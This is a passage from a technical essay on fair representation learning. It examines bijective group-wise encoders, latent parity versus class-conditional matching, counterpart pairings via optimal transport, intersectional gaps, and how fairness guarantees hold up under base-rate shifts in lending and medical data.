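The results do allow a check of the claim that, under class-conditional matching, the groups' log-odds differ by a constant. Parikh and colleagues calculated how much one would have to add to each group's predicted log-odds to make its average score equal its base rate. If the codes match within each class, the two corrections should differ by about as much as the log-odds of the base rates:

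| | Expected difference | Class-conditional matching | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.95 | 1.80 | 0.32 |
| Dutch census | 1.88 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| Communities and Crime | 2.53 | 2.34 | 2.10 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS | 1.31 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| Edema | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

The measured differences are close to the expected ones on all seven tasks. Matching harmed calibration most where the ordinary network had been well calibrated. For edema, the ordinary network's corrections for men and women were almost equal, and class-conditional matching made them differ by 0.58. The Dutch network was already badly calibrated by sex, so matching could do little further harm.

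On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues tried equalising only the two groups' average scores within each outcome class, a weaker requirement that might look attractive because of the constant offset. The averages matched perfectly at the higher penalties, but the equalized-odds gap remained between 0.05 and 0.08, no real improvement on the ordinary network's 0.055. Error rates depend on how many people fall on each side of the cutoff, which can differ between distributions with the same average.

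### What the codes still reveal

To measure leakage, Parikh and colleagues trained separate classifiers, called probes, to guess the group from the codes. They trained logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks on data from people set aside for this purpose, and reported the most successful probe.

Latent parity hid the group only from probes that ignored the outcome. On the Dutch data, the best probe's AUC was 0.52, barely above chance. When the probes compared only people with the same outcome, the AUC was 0.79, slightly higher than for the ordinary network (0.77). On Adult, the two figures were 0.58 and 0.85. Someone who knows the outcome, such as a lender reviewing old loans, could therefore infer much more about the group than someone who doesn't.

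Class-conditional matching had the opposite effect. On the tabular data, the best within-class probes reached an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.57. The overall AUC for the Dutch codes was 0.68, which doesn't indicate failure because the groups' base rates are 42 points apart, so the outcome alone predicts the group with an AUC of 0.71.

Matching was harder on X-rays. The within-class AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.59 for edema and 0.62 for cardiomegaly, but none of the 18 class-conditional encoders met the target of near-chance performance. An AUC of 0.59 implies a statistical distance of at least 0.09 in one of the outcome classes. A classifier that uses the codes could therefore have a TPR or FPR gap of 9 points or more, several times the gap of the classifier that Parikh and colleagues tested. The protected group was much harder to predict from that classifier's scores than from the codes, with within-class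 AUCs of about 0.51. These results could be good enough for a hospital with one diagnostic model, but they should not satisfy an owner who releases the codes to other hospitals.

These measurements don't show why the match is imperfect. Unequal predictability sets a minimum gap for bijective encoders, but poor density estimates and imperfect training could also contribute. An owner could find out by estimating D₀ and D₁ before training; if they are far apart, a larger flow will not help.

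### When one label covers different conditions

Even a perfect match within each class could hide important differences in disease severity between groups, which worries Parikh and colleagues. Suppose that among patients with edema, severity is spread evenly from 1 to 5 in women and from 3 to 7 in men. The encoder could match the codes by leaving women's severity unchanged and subtracting 2 from men's. A man with a severity of 6 would then have the same code as a woman with a severity of 4.

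Both patients have edema, so equalized odds still holds for any rule that detects it. But suppose another team uses the codes to choose patients for intensive care, which patients need if their severity exceeds 5. The man needs it and the woman doesn't, but no rule based on the codes can tell them apart. The same could happen in lending if "repaid" covers both people who always paid on time and people who paid only after several reminders.

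The owner can reduce the problem by matching within finer categories, such as mild and severe edema. That requires data on severity and leaves fewer people in each category. It also adds constraints for a bijective encoder, because each pair of categories must then be equally distinguishable in both groups.

Parikh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "there is no reason to prefer marginal representation invariance", their term for latent parity. Their evidence supports this when the diagnosis is known and the goal is equal error rates. The conclusion goes too far for an owner whose obligation concerns selection rates, since class-conditional matching left a parity gap of 0.27 on the Dutch data. Class-conditional matching also protects only the outcome used in training, whereas latent parity limits selection gaps for any outcome a later consumer predicts.

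## Which individuals end up treated alike?

Matching the distributions of two groups' codes, overall or within each outcome class, equalises decision rates but doesn't specify which individuals get the same decision. An encoder with one bijection per group determines this for every model that uses its codes, because it gives each person the same code as one particular record in the other group. Many pairings satisfy latent parity equally well, and some would be hard to defend to the people involved.

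### Everyone has a counterpart

To find the counterpart of a person in group a with features x, the owner encodes x and runs the code backwards through the other group's encoder:

x̃ = f₁₋ₐ⁻¹(fₐ(x)).

In the test-score example, scores follow N(0,1) in group 0 and N(2,1) in group 1. Subtracting 2 from group 1's scores gives someone in group 0 who scored 1 the same code as someone in group 1 who scored 3. A consumer who sees only codes can't approve one and refuse the other, except by lottery. A person's counterpart, meaning someone in the other group with the same code, need not be a real person. Balunović and colleagues computed counterparts for US communities and found that they were usually not in the dataset.

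The owner could instead encode group 1's scores as 2 − x. The normal distribution is symmetric, so these codes also follow N(0,1) and Δ is still 0. But group 0's best scorers then share codes with group 1's worst. A lender who approves people with codes above 0 approves half of each group under either encoder. In group 1, the people approved are those who scored above 2 if the encoder is x − 2, and those who scored below 2 if it is 2 − x.

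The same trick works for any encoder. Let m be an invertible map that leaves the distribution of codes unchanged. If the owner replaces f₁(x) with m(f₁(x)), latent parity still holds, but everyone whose code changes gets a new counterpart. If the codes have several dimensions and follow a standard normal distribution, every rotation leaves that distribution unchanged, so there are infinitely many possible pairings.

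Training Fair Normalizing Flows to predict Y discourages pairing likely repayers with likely defaulters, but the loss has no term for how similar the paired people are in other ways.

For categorical data, the sorting rule depends only on how common each record is. Young nurses who rent could share a code with retired homeowners because both records make up 2% of their groups. The pairing can also be unstable. If two records in the same group have estimated shares of 2.0% and 2.1%, a little more data could reverse their order, and everyone with either record would get a new counterpart.

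### Similar people, similar treatment

In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a standard for individuals: people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. Formally, a predictor h is individually fair if

D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′,

where d measures how different two people are, D measures how different their predictions are, and L is a constant. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that this is equivalent to a form of stability. If everyone's features move by at most ρ, no prediction moves by more than Lρ.

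Encoders that achieve latent parity usually fail to treat similar people from different groups similarly. Two applicants from different groups who both scored 1 are at distance 0, so by this standard they should receive the same prediction. The encoder that subtracts 2 from scores in group 1 gives that group's applicant a code of −1 and the other a code of 1, so a lender with a cutoff at 0 refuses the first and approves the second.

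We can work out how common such cases must be. Suppose both encoders are invertible on all possible records, and ask what share of a group would get a different code if they kept their features but belonged to the other group. For either group, that share is at least

Δ(features) − Δ(codes).

To see why, suppose group 1 were encoded with group 0's encoder. Both groups would then share one bijection, so the distance between them would stay at Δ(features). With its own encoder, group 1's codes are only Δ(codes) away from group 0's. By the triangle inequality, the two encodings of group 1 have distributions that differ by at least Δ(features) − Δ(codes), so at least that share of group 1 is coded differently by the two encoders. The same argument applies to group 0.

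For the test scores, at least 68% of each group must be encoded differently because of their group, and the encoder that subtracts 2 does this to everyone. When the difference between groups is large, an encoder that hides it better must encode more people differently because of their group.

*Fairness Through Awareness* shows that treating similar people similarly guarantees parity if and only if the earthmover distance between the groups is small. This distance is the smallest average amount by which one group's members would have to move to reproduce the other group's distribution. For the test scores, it is 2 points. If a predicted chance of repayment can rise by at most 0.1 per point, the two groups' average predictions can differ by up to 0.2. To make the averages equal, the lender would need a flatter rule or a different rule for each group.

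Within a group, a continuous flow gives similar people similar codes. For example, two members of group 1 who scored 3.0 and 3.1 receive codes of 1.0 and 1.1. Sorting categorical records by probability doesn't guarantee this, because two records that differ in one answer can have very different probabilities.

### Is this unequal treatment?

US law distinguishes disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms a protected group, from disparate treatment, where someone treats people differently because of their group. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) argue that some methods reduce disparate impact through disparate treatment, even when the model never receives the protected attribute.

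Lohaus and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities, with a penalty on the demographic parity gap. For 71 of 72 combinations of task and protected attribute, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to read from the network's last layer. The networks seemed to infer each person's group and adjust their decisions for it. To test this, the researchers approximated each network as the sum of an ordinary prediction and a group prediction, then replaced each person's group prediction with the median for the other group. This changed up to 30% of decisions in the fairest networks that judged whether a face was "attractive". Retraining a network from a different random start changed only about 7%.

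An encoder with one bijection per group moves the unequal treatment from the consumer to the data owner, who doesn't have to infer the group. In the test-score example, a cutoff at code 0 is a cutoff at 0 points for group 0 and at 2 points for group 1. Lohaus and colleagues did not test fair representations and don't expect their findings to carry over, because a code that hides the group can't support separate rules for each group. This is true of the consumer, who treats equal codes equally, but the data owner has already applied a different bijection to each group.

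Lohaus and colleagues explain that a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the US employment discrimination law, forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as affirmative action. They regard disparate treatment as a concern in education and housing too, and conclude that legal reform is needed to permit fair machine learning. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately forbids discrimination by race or sex, so a US lender that feeds either into its encoder takes a similar legal risk. Lohaus and colleagues say EU law leaves more room to correct indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact. Their account dates from 2022, so an owner should check the current rules before even collecting the attribute.

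#### When equal features mean different things

A defender of group-wise encoding can reply that the same features can be evidence of different things in different groups. For example, a two-year gap in a job history may usually mean parental leave in one group and unemployment in the other. Similarly, if coaching adds 2 points to the test scores of everyone in group 1, subtracting 2 from those scores makes them comparable with the other group's.

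We can't tell from the features alone whether this reply is right, because the distributions would look the same if group 1 simply had more of the skill that the test measures. Outcomes offer a partial check, because if a score of 3 in group 1 means the same as a score of 1 in group 0, people with those scores should repay equally often.

Some pairs must fail this check when base rates differ, because under latent parity the average difference between counterparts' chances of repaying equals the gap in base rates, however the owner pairs people. To defend treating all these pairs alike, the lender would have to argue that the recorded outcomes are distorted or that equal selection rates matter more than equal risk.

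### Pairing people at the lowest cost

One way to choose among pairings is to keep counterparts as similar as possible. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that dates back to Gaspard Monge's work in 1781, looks for the map T that turns one distribution into another at the lowest average cost. If the cost is squared distance, the aim is to minimise

E[ ‖X − T(X)‖² | A = 0 ]

over all maps T that carry group 0's distribution to group 1's. The owner can then leave group 0 unchanged and encode group 1 with the inverse of T, as long as T is invertible.

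For two one-dimensional normal distributions with averages μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, the best map is

T(x) = μ₁ + (σ₁/σ₀) · (x − μ₀).

The optimal transport map, μ₁ + (σ₁/σ₀)(x − μ₀), matches each person with a counterpart in the other group who is the same number of standard deviations above or below that group's average. The mean squared distance between counterparts is (μ₀ − μ₁)² + (σ₀ − σ₁)². Replacing the plus sign before σ₁/σ₀ with a minus reverses the order of people and increases this distance to (μ₀ − μ₁)² + (σ₀ + σ₁)². For the test scores, the two values are 4 and 8, so optimal transport selects the encoder x − 2 over 2 − x.

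For any single continuous feature, the best map pairs people who have the same rank within their groups. Suppose a < b are two scores in group 0 and c < d are two scores in group 1. The sum of squared differences is 2(b − a)(d − c) larger when a is paired with d and b with c than when a is paired with c and b with d. Swapping partners in such pairs therefore always lowers the sum, until the two groups are in the same order.

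With several features, the answer depends on how the owner measures distance. Suppose each group has two members:

| | Income | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, Ana | 30 thousand | 30 |
| Group 0, Ben | 50 thousand | 50 |
| Group 1, Carl | 30 thousand | 50 |
| Group 1, Dora | 50 thousand | 30 |

With income in thousands and age in years, both pairings have the same total distance. If the owner records age in months, the pairing with the smallest total distance matches people of equal age, so Ana's counterpart is Dora. If the owner instead records income in single units of currency, Ana's counterpart is Carl, who has the same income. Rescaling the features avoids an accidental choice of units but still weights the features in some way. Individual fairness has the same difficulty, since somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

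### Every fair score implies a pairing

The problem of choosing counterparts also arises without encoders. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Through Matching*, prove that any score with the same distribution in both groups implies a matching between them in which matched people receive equal scores. For continuous features, if the score distributions differ by a statistical distance of δ, there is still a matching in which scores differ by at most 2δ on average. An auditor can recover the matching from two samples of equal size by sorting each group by score and pairing people of equal rank.

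The simplest example has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. One model approves everyone above ½, and another approves the upper half of group 0 and the lower half of group 1. Both select 50% of each group, so comparing selection rates doesn't distinguish them. But the second model's implicit matching pairs people whose feature values differ by ½, and among people above ½ it approves everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1.

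An ordinary fair model implicitly matches individuals across groups, and its developer may never look at the matching. With group-wise bijections, the data owner picks one matching, and every consumer's model uses it. A bad choice therefore does more damage, but it is also easier to find because the owner can compute any individual's counterpart directly.

Kim and colleagues turn their theorem into a training method. They choose the matching first, usually by optimal transport within random batches of people, and then penalise a model for giving matched people different scores. They compared it with three other methods for demographic parity. On the Dutch census data, with the overall gap in men's and women's average scores held at 0.12, the results for married and unmarried people were:

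| Selection gap between men and women | Matching method | Other three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 0.20 | 0.24–0.37 |
| Not married | 0.07 | 0.06–0.13 |

Every model hid a larger gap among married people, though the matching method reduced it most.

The paper also reports how often a decision stays the same when only the protected attribute in a person's record is changed. On the Adult dataset, 93.5% of decisions stayed the same with the matching method, against 89.9–91.5% with the others. The matching method came first on two other datasets. On the bank marketing data, one competitor did slightly better (97.8% against 97.2%), although the paper describes the matching method's advantage as consistent.

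A matching that keeps matched people close on average can still leave a large gap between the two groups' scores within small subsets of people. Kim and colleagues state a theorem that bounds the gap in any subset by the typical distance between matched people, plus two other terms. But their proof uses the distance averaged over the whole group where it needs the average within the subset. Suppose 98% of each group have a feature value x close to 0.5, 1% are close to 0 and 1% are close to 1. A model scores group 0 as 1 − x and group 1 as x. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, and the root-mean-square distance between matched people is only 0.14. The theorem as printed would limit the gap in every subset to about 0.14, but among people with values near 0 the gap is almost 1.

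#### Taking the outcome into account

Kim and colleagues also try a cost that includes the outcome:

‖x − x′‖² + α · |y − y′|.

A large α pairs people with the same label wherever possible, such as repayers with repayers. On Adult, this raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points at each of two fairness levels and reduced the gap in true-positive rates from 5.2 to 4.3 points and from 3.1 to 2.1. However, the paired people were less similar in their features. Even a large α can't give everyone a counterpart with the same label. The rates of high income among men and women in Adult differ by about 20 points, so at least a fifth of each group must have a counterpart with the other label.

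Using a matching only as a training constraint reduces accuracy less than using it to transform the data. On the Adult dataset, with the two groups' average scores differing by about 0.06, the matching method reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for an earlier encoder that moves the features along an optimal transport map. But the constraint applies only to the model trained with it.

### What would this person have been like?

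A more ambitious way to choose a person's counterpart is to ask what their features would have been in the other group. The survey *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) defines a prediction as counterfactually fair if it is the same for the actual person and for this hypothetical version of them.

The usual definition relies on a structural causal model, in which each feature is a function of its causes and a hidden factor U, such as aptitude or luck. Suppose a test score for group a is x = gₐ(u), where each gₐ is invertible and U has the same distribution in both groups. To compute a counterfactual, one infers u from the person's actual score and applies the other group's function to u.

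If the owner knew these functions, it could use their inverses as encoders, and the code would then be u. Latent parity would hold, and each person would have the same code as their counterfactual, so every predictor on the codes would be counterfactually fair.

The data don't determine the functions g₀ and g₁. Let g₀(u) = u, with U following N(0,1). Both g₁(u) = 2 + u and g₁(u) = 2 − u produce N(2,1) in group 1. If g₁(u) = 2 + u, someone in group 0 who scored 1 would have scored 3 in group 1, but if g₁(u) = 2 − u, they would still have scored 1. No sample can show which function is correct, because nobody is observed in both groups.

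*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) proves that an extra assumption is enough to identify counterfactuals for a single continuous feature. The true function must be smooth and either strictly increasing in the hidden factor for every value of the feature's causes or strictly decreasing for every value. More luck or aptitude then moves the score in the same direction in both groups, so a person's counterfactual is the person of equal rank in the other group. This assumption rules out the combination of u and 2 − u, and under it optimal transport and causal reasoning give the same counterfactual.

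When there are several features, *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) builds a model one variable at a time, using the unique non-decreasing map from normally distributed noise to each variable's distribution given its causes. If education affects income, for example, a woman at the 80th percentile of income among women with her education would move to the 80th percentile among men with the education she would have had as a man. The owner has to know which features cause which. The paper also allows other choices, which it calls normalizations, that express different conceptions of a counterfactual.

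Optimal transport over all features at once doesn't need such a causal order, and *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) proposes it as a practical substitute when the causal model is unknown. Kim and colleagues give one case in which the substitute is exact. In that case, the features depend on each other linearly, with the same coefficients in both groups, and the noise is normal, with variances that differ between the groups only by one common factor. Loan records with job categories and many zero incomes don't satisfy these conditions.

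A bijective encoder also gives a more definite counterfactual than most causal knowledge supports. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) points out that a deterministic matching gives probability one to a single answer to "what would X have been?" and zero to all others. An owner who uses optimal transport can reasonably say that counterparts are similar, but should not tell applicants that a counterpart is who they would have been in the other group.

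### Gaps at the intersections

People belong to more than one protected group, and a match between men and women can hide large gaps among, say, white applicants. Suppose one component of the code is a single bit Z with these frequencies:

| Applicants with Z = 1 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Black | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Suppose a code Z is 1 for half the men and half the women, and also for half the white and half the Black applicants. An owner who checks sex and race separately finds Δ = 0 both times. But a lender who approves everyone with Z = 1 could approve 80% of white men and 20% of white women. This can happen when the encoder mostly pairs white men with Black women and Black men with white women.

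The direct solution is to treat the four cells as four groups, give each its own encoder and match all four latent distributions. The number of cells doubles with every yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes produce 1,024 cells, many with too few people to estimate a density reliably.

For subgroups that are not themselves protected, such as regions, the owner can take the easier option of leaving the region unchanged in the code and matching men with women inside each region. Under latent parity, the two groups also match within any subset defined by the codes, because the subset and every part of it are equally common in both groups. However, if 70% of the men and 60% of the women live in cities, a code that shows who lives in a city can't have a Δ below 0.1. The owner must then choose between exact parity overall and pairing people only with others from the same kind of place.

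### What a rejected applicant would have to change

Because the encoders are invertible, the owner can also translate a decision made on codes back into ordinary features. Balunović and colleagues used this for recourse, which means telling a rejected applicant what change would have reversed the decision. They worked with the Law School data, which has three features: the score on the LSAT admission test, the undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and the college to which the person applied. The flows trained only to match white and non-white applicants, and a classifier predicted admission from the codes. For each rejected applicant, they proceeded as follows:

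1. Find the nearest code in the dataset that the classifier accepts.
2. Move in a straight line from the applicant's code towards it until the decision changes.
3. Run the resulting code backwards through the flow for the applicant's own group.

The average changes, for cases in which the college stayed the same, were:

| | LSAT | GPA |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white applicants | +4.2 | +0.7 |
| White applicants | +7.7 | +0.6 |

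These figures don't prove that white applicants faced a stricter standard, because the rejected applicants in the two groups may have been at different distances from acceptance. Encoding each group separately can also produce such a difference by itself. If the code measures standard deviations from the group's average, and LSAT scores have a standard deviation of 5 in one group and 9 in the other, moving half a unit in the code changes one applicant's score by 2.5 points and the other's by 4.5.

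Balunović and colleagues also call the result of this search "potentially crude". A straight line towards one accepted code may not lead to the smallest change in features, or to one that an applicant could make. They left out cases in which the college changed, because advice to change college may be of no use to some applicants.

Invertibility lets the data owner convert a code directly back into features. With an ordinary encoder, the owner would have to search for suitable features or train a second network to guess them. A lender that buys codes can't do the conversion alone, because it requires both the encoder and the applicant's group. The lender would therefore need the data owner's help to explain a refusal in terms of income or debts.

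Before releasing anything, the owner can use the same calculation to list a sample of people beside their counterparts, then ask loan officers or members of both groups whether each pair should receive the same decision. If a lender's encoder paired young nurses with retired homeowners, these reviewers would quickly notice, whereas a certificate of Δ = 0 would not reveal it.

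## Does the guarantee survive new tasks and new populations?

Latent parity still holds for a new task on the same people, because Δ compares the two groups' codes and does not use an outcome. The guarantee does not extend to a new population, where a change in base rates alone can break parity. Class-conditional latent parity still holds after a change in base rates, but it covers only the outcome used in training.

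### A new task for the same people

Suppose the lender trained its encoder to help predict repayment, and an insurer now wants to use the codes to predict who will buy a policy. The demographic parity gap of the insurer's predictions is still at most Δ, even if the lender doesn't know about the new task.

The codes may be of little use for a new task, though. In the four-cluster example, an encoding allowed almost perfect prediction of one label but made another unpredictable.

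Balunović and colleagues tried such a transfer on the Health data. They trained an encoder to help predict the Charlson index, which estimates ten-year survival, then trained new classifiers on its codes to predict a patient's main group of medical conditions. The encoder reduced Δ from 0.99 to 0.31. Accuracy stayed at 73.8% for the condition group MSC2a3 and fell from 75.4% to 73.1% for METAB3.

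The losses are small, but two labels are limited evidence, and accuracies near 75% are hard to judge without knowing how common the conditions are. If a quarter of patients have a condition, a classifier that always predicts "no" is right 75% of the time. A Δ of 0.31 also lets a hostile consumer select the two age groups at rates 31 points apart on either task. Balunović and colleagues point out that an invertible encoder needs no extra training term to preserve information for later tasks. The code and the group together do preserve that information, but the new classifiers had only the code.

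### One encoder, two outcomes

Equalized odds is defined for a particular outcome, so matching repayers across the two groups does not guarantee equalized odds for predicting who buys insurance. *Impossibility results for fair representations* proves that training for both outcomes does not solve this problem in general. If two tasks share a population and the groups' base rates differ for at least one of them, no encoder can allow perfect prediction of both outcomes and also guarantee that every rule on its codes satisfies equalized odds for both.

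To see why, suppose the codes reveal who will repay and who will buy. Let u be the share of repayers who buy and v the share of defaulters who buy. One possible rule selects the buyers. If that rule satisfies equalized odds for repayment, u and v are the same in both groups. Another possible rule selects the repayers. Among buyers, the odds of being a repayer are

πₐ / (1 − πₐ) · u / v,

and equalized odds for buying requires these odds to be the same in both groups as well. That is possible only if π0 = π1. (If v is zero, the same argument works with people who don't buy.)

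With the lender's base rates of 60% and 30%, suppose half of the repayers and a fifth of the defaulters in each group buy a policy. Repayers then make up 79% of the buyers in group 0 and 52% in group 1, so an insurer that targets likely repayers would reach a larger share of group 0's buyers.

The theorem has a trivial exception that the paper's lemma omits. If one outcome is the exact opposite of the other, such as repaying and defaulting, a code that satisfies equalized odds for one also satisfies it for the other, whatever the base rates. The theorem is also about every possible rule, so it matters most to an owner who distrusts its consumers. An insurer that predicted buyers perfectly, for example, would satisfy equalized odds automatically.

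If the owner doesn't know the new task, the paper states that no useful encoder can guarantee equalized odds, even if the population stays fixed, but its proof changes the population. A short argument proves the claim for a fixed population. For any rule on the codes that selects some but not all members of each group, the new outcome could be 1 for the people the rule selects in group 0 and the people it rejects in group 1, and 0 for everyone else. The rule is then always right in group 0 and always wrong in group 1, so both error-rate gaps equal 1.

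### The worst new population

A guarantee of demographic parity carries over to new tasks but may fail in a new population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* gives the example of two job openings that need similar skills but attract different applicants. It proves that every rule that selects some kinds of people and refuses others has a large parity gap in some population. Because the rule is not constant, it must select some kind of person in one group and refuse some kind in the other. In a population of only these two kinds, the rule selects all of one group and none of the other.

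The paper's encoder takes a person's record, which may include the group, so a pair of bijections f₀ and f₁ counts as one encoder and all these impossibility results apply to it. In the test-score example, the owner leaves group 0's scores unchanged and subtracts 2 from group 1's. If everyone in a new population's group 0 scores 1 and everyone in its group 1 scores 2, then group 0's code is 1, group 1's code is 0, and Δ = 1.

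The paper concludes that the search for generally fair representations is "basically a futile effort". This seems too harsh, because no lender will meet a population in which everyone in a group has the same record. Shen and colleagues describe their own guarantees as complementary, since they show what a code can achieve when the population doesn't shift. Between these extremes, an owner with bijective encoders can say how much a given shift matters. If group a's distribution of features moves by a statistical distance of ηₐ, then

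new Δ ≤ old Δ + η₀ + η₁.

This is the same inequality as for bad density estimates, with the shift in place of the estimation error. The bound can be very loose when both groups change in the same way. If both groups' average test scores rise by half a point, the codes still match, but the inequality only guarantees that Δ is at most about 0.39.

A change in the groups' relative sizes does not by itself weaken the guarantee, because demographic parity compares rates within groups. A rule that selects half of each group satisfies it whatever the groups' sizes. The paper suggests otherwise with its example of an encoder trained on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. The branch's small numbers are a problem because, at a 50% approval rate, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage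 points, even if Δ = 0 in the population the applicants come from.

### When only base rates change

A milder kind of shift changes the proportion of each group that has the positive outcome (π0 and π1) but leaves the distribution of features X given outcome Y and group A the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies how this shift affects a fixed decision rule.

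The encoder is fixed too, so the codes of repayers and of defaulters in each group keep their distributions. Δ(Z | Y = 1) and Δ(Z | Y = 0) therefore stay the same, and class-conditional latent parity survives. Every rule also keeps its true-positive and false-positive rates in each group, even on codes that the owner never matched by outcome, so any existing gap in those rates between the groups remains.

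Latent parity is lost because the base rate sets the mix of repayers' and defaulters' codes in each group. When the base rate changes from πₐ to πₐ′, the group's distribution of codes moves by a statistical distance of

| πₐ′ − πₐ | · Dₐ,

where Dₐ is the distance between repayers and defaulters in group a. If the codes matched exactly and only one group's base rate changes, this is the new Δ. A bijection can't alter Dₐ, so no choice of flows makes latent parity more robust to this kind of shift. The better the features predict the outcome, the faster parity is lost.

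The lender's ranking code has D = 1 in both groups. Suppose group 1's base rate rises from 30% to 40%. All of group 1's repayers have codes in the top band, so a rule that approves everyone in this band now approves 40% of group 1 but still 30% of group 0.

An equal rise in both groups' base rates doesn't help much. If group 0's base rate also rises by 10 points, to 70%, Δ is about 0.09. The worst rule approves only the middle band, which now contains 35% of group 0 and 26% of group 1. Group 0's members in that band are repayers and group 1's are defaulters, so more repayment increases the share of group 0 in the band and reduces the share of group 1.

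For a single rule, a group's selection rate changes by (πₐ′ − πₐ) · (TPRₐ − FPRₐ). Asiaee and Aryan conclude that an informative rule can satisfy demographic parity both before and after a shift only if

(π0′ − π0) · (TPR₀ − FPR₀) = (π1′ − π1) · (TPR₁ − FPR₁),

which would usually be a coincidence. They also remark that parity survives when both base rates change by the same proportion, but this doesn't follow from their formula. The lender's rule that approves the top 45% of codes is a counterexample. If both base rates rise by a fifth, to 72% and 36%, it approves 54% of group 0 and about 50% of group 1.

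Precision also changes with the base rate. A rule with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% has a precision of 80% when the base rate is 50%, but only 50% when the base rate is 20%. Codes that satisfied sufficiency can therefore violate it after base rates change.

#### Is the assumption realistic?

The assumption is most plausible when more people get a disease but its symptoms stay the same. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a new contraceptive pill that makes a disease more common among women. Their other example, updated diagnostic criteria that fit one group better, is less convincing, because new criteria usually add patients with different symptoms to the positive class.

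Lending is also a doubtful case. In a recession, people with good credit records lose their jobs and default, so the new defaulters don't resemble the old ones, and there is no special reason to expect class-conditional parity to hold.

### The shift test

Parikh and colleagues tested the prediction by training encoders on data in which they had made the two groups' base rates equal. They then evaluated the codes on test sets with increasingly unequal base rates, keeping the features of each group's positive and negative cases the same. The table compares the start with the largest shift:

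| | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Latent parity | 0.02 → 0.19 | not guaranteed |
| Class-conditional matching | 0.01 → 0.32 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

The equalized-odds gap stayed small, as the derivation predicts. Class-conditional matching lost more demographic parity than latent parity did. The loss is proportional to TPR − FPR, and the flows for latent parity were trained without the outcome, so their codes probably predicted it less well. The smaller loss therefore doesn't show that latent parity is more robust. The caption to these results describes the loss under class-conditional matching as exactly the base-rate gap, which would be true only for a perfect classifier.

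Asiaee and Aryan found the same pattern on synthetic data. Their equalized-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 for every shift, while the parity gap ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2. Both tests create the shift by resampling or simulation, so they confirm the algebra but can't show how often real populations change this way.

### Estimating new base rates without outcomes

A lender may wait years to learn who repays, but if the assumption holds, it can estimate the new base rates immediately. Asiaee and Aryan use a known classifier as a measuring instrument. The lender knows the classifier's TPR and FPR in each group from old data and can observe its current selection rate s, so it can solve the earlier selection-rate formula for the base rate:

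π = (s − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose the classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, and it now selects 44% of group 1. The group's new base rate is (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 40%. With 500 people, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

Their method then adjusts each group's predicted probabilities to the new base rate and picks a threshold for each group that equalises selection rates. On Adult, with base rates moved to 15% and 40%, it reduced an ordinary classifier's parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and its accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. On synthetic data, about 500 unlabelled people per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05. Most of the improvement there came from the thresholds, since equalising selection rates without adjusting the probabilities gave a gap of 0.023, against 0.020 for the full method. Both versions raised the equalized-odds gap from about 0.03 to 0.15.

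A consumer who receives only codes can't use this method because it needs each person's group. The data owner could instead use the estimated base rates to retrain the encoders. If group 1's base rate has risen from 30% to 40%, the owner can give each old repayer in that group a weight of 0.40/0.30 ≈ 1.33 and each old defaulter a weight of 0.60/0.70 ≈ 0.86. The weighted records, which include outcomes, represent the new population.

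### What to check again, and how often

Which data the owner needs depends on what has changed:

| Change | Latent parity | Class-conditional latent parity |
|---|---|---|
| New outcome, same people | No new check | Labels for the new outcome |
| Relative size of the groups | No new check | No new check |
| Base rates only | Recent features and groups | No new check |
| Features of people with the same outcome | Recent features and groups | Recent features, groups and outcomes |

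Class-conditional parity is more robust in theory than latent parity, but it is harder to check. The owner needs outcomes to confirm that only the base rates have changed, and for a five-year loan these describe people who applied years ago. Latent parity can be checked on this month's applicants.

Rerunning the old adversary on new people would give only a lower bound on Δ. The owner has to re-estimate both groups' densities or, if it releases only a few codes, count how many new people from each group receive each code.

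The formula for base-rate shifts gives a rough guide to how often Δ needs rechecking, though the right schedule varies by owner. Suppose the certified Δ is 0.05 and the contract allows 0.10. If one group's base rate drifts by 2 points a year relative to a stable second group, and D is 0.6, Δ grows by at most 0.012 a year, so the margin lasts about four years. In a recession, the margin could be gone in a few months. A yearly check seems reasonable when conditions are stable, with an extra one before the codes are used for a new branch, a new product or any other new source of applicants.

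Each repair also requires every consumer to retrain its models, because retrained encoders give the same person a different code. Until a consumer does so, its old model's selection gap is still at most the new Δ, but the model's predictions may be wrong.

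## When is latent parity the right requirement, and who bears its cost?

Latent parity is easiest to defend when a data owner believes the recorded differences between the groups aren't real, distrusts the recorded outcomes and can't supervise whoever uses the codes. If the differences are real, the encoder hides information needed for good decisions. In lending, this can hurt creditworthy applicants, the lender or borrowers who default, depending on where the lender sets its cutoff.

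### Do the groups differ, or only their records?

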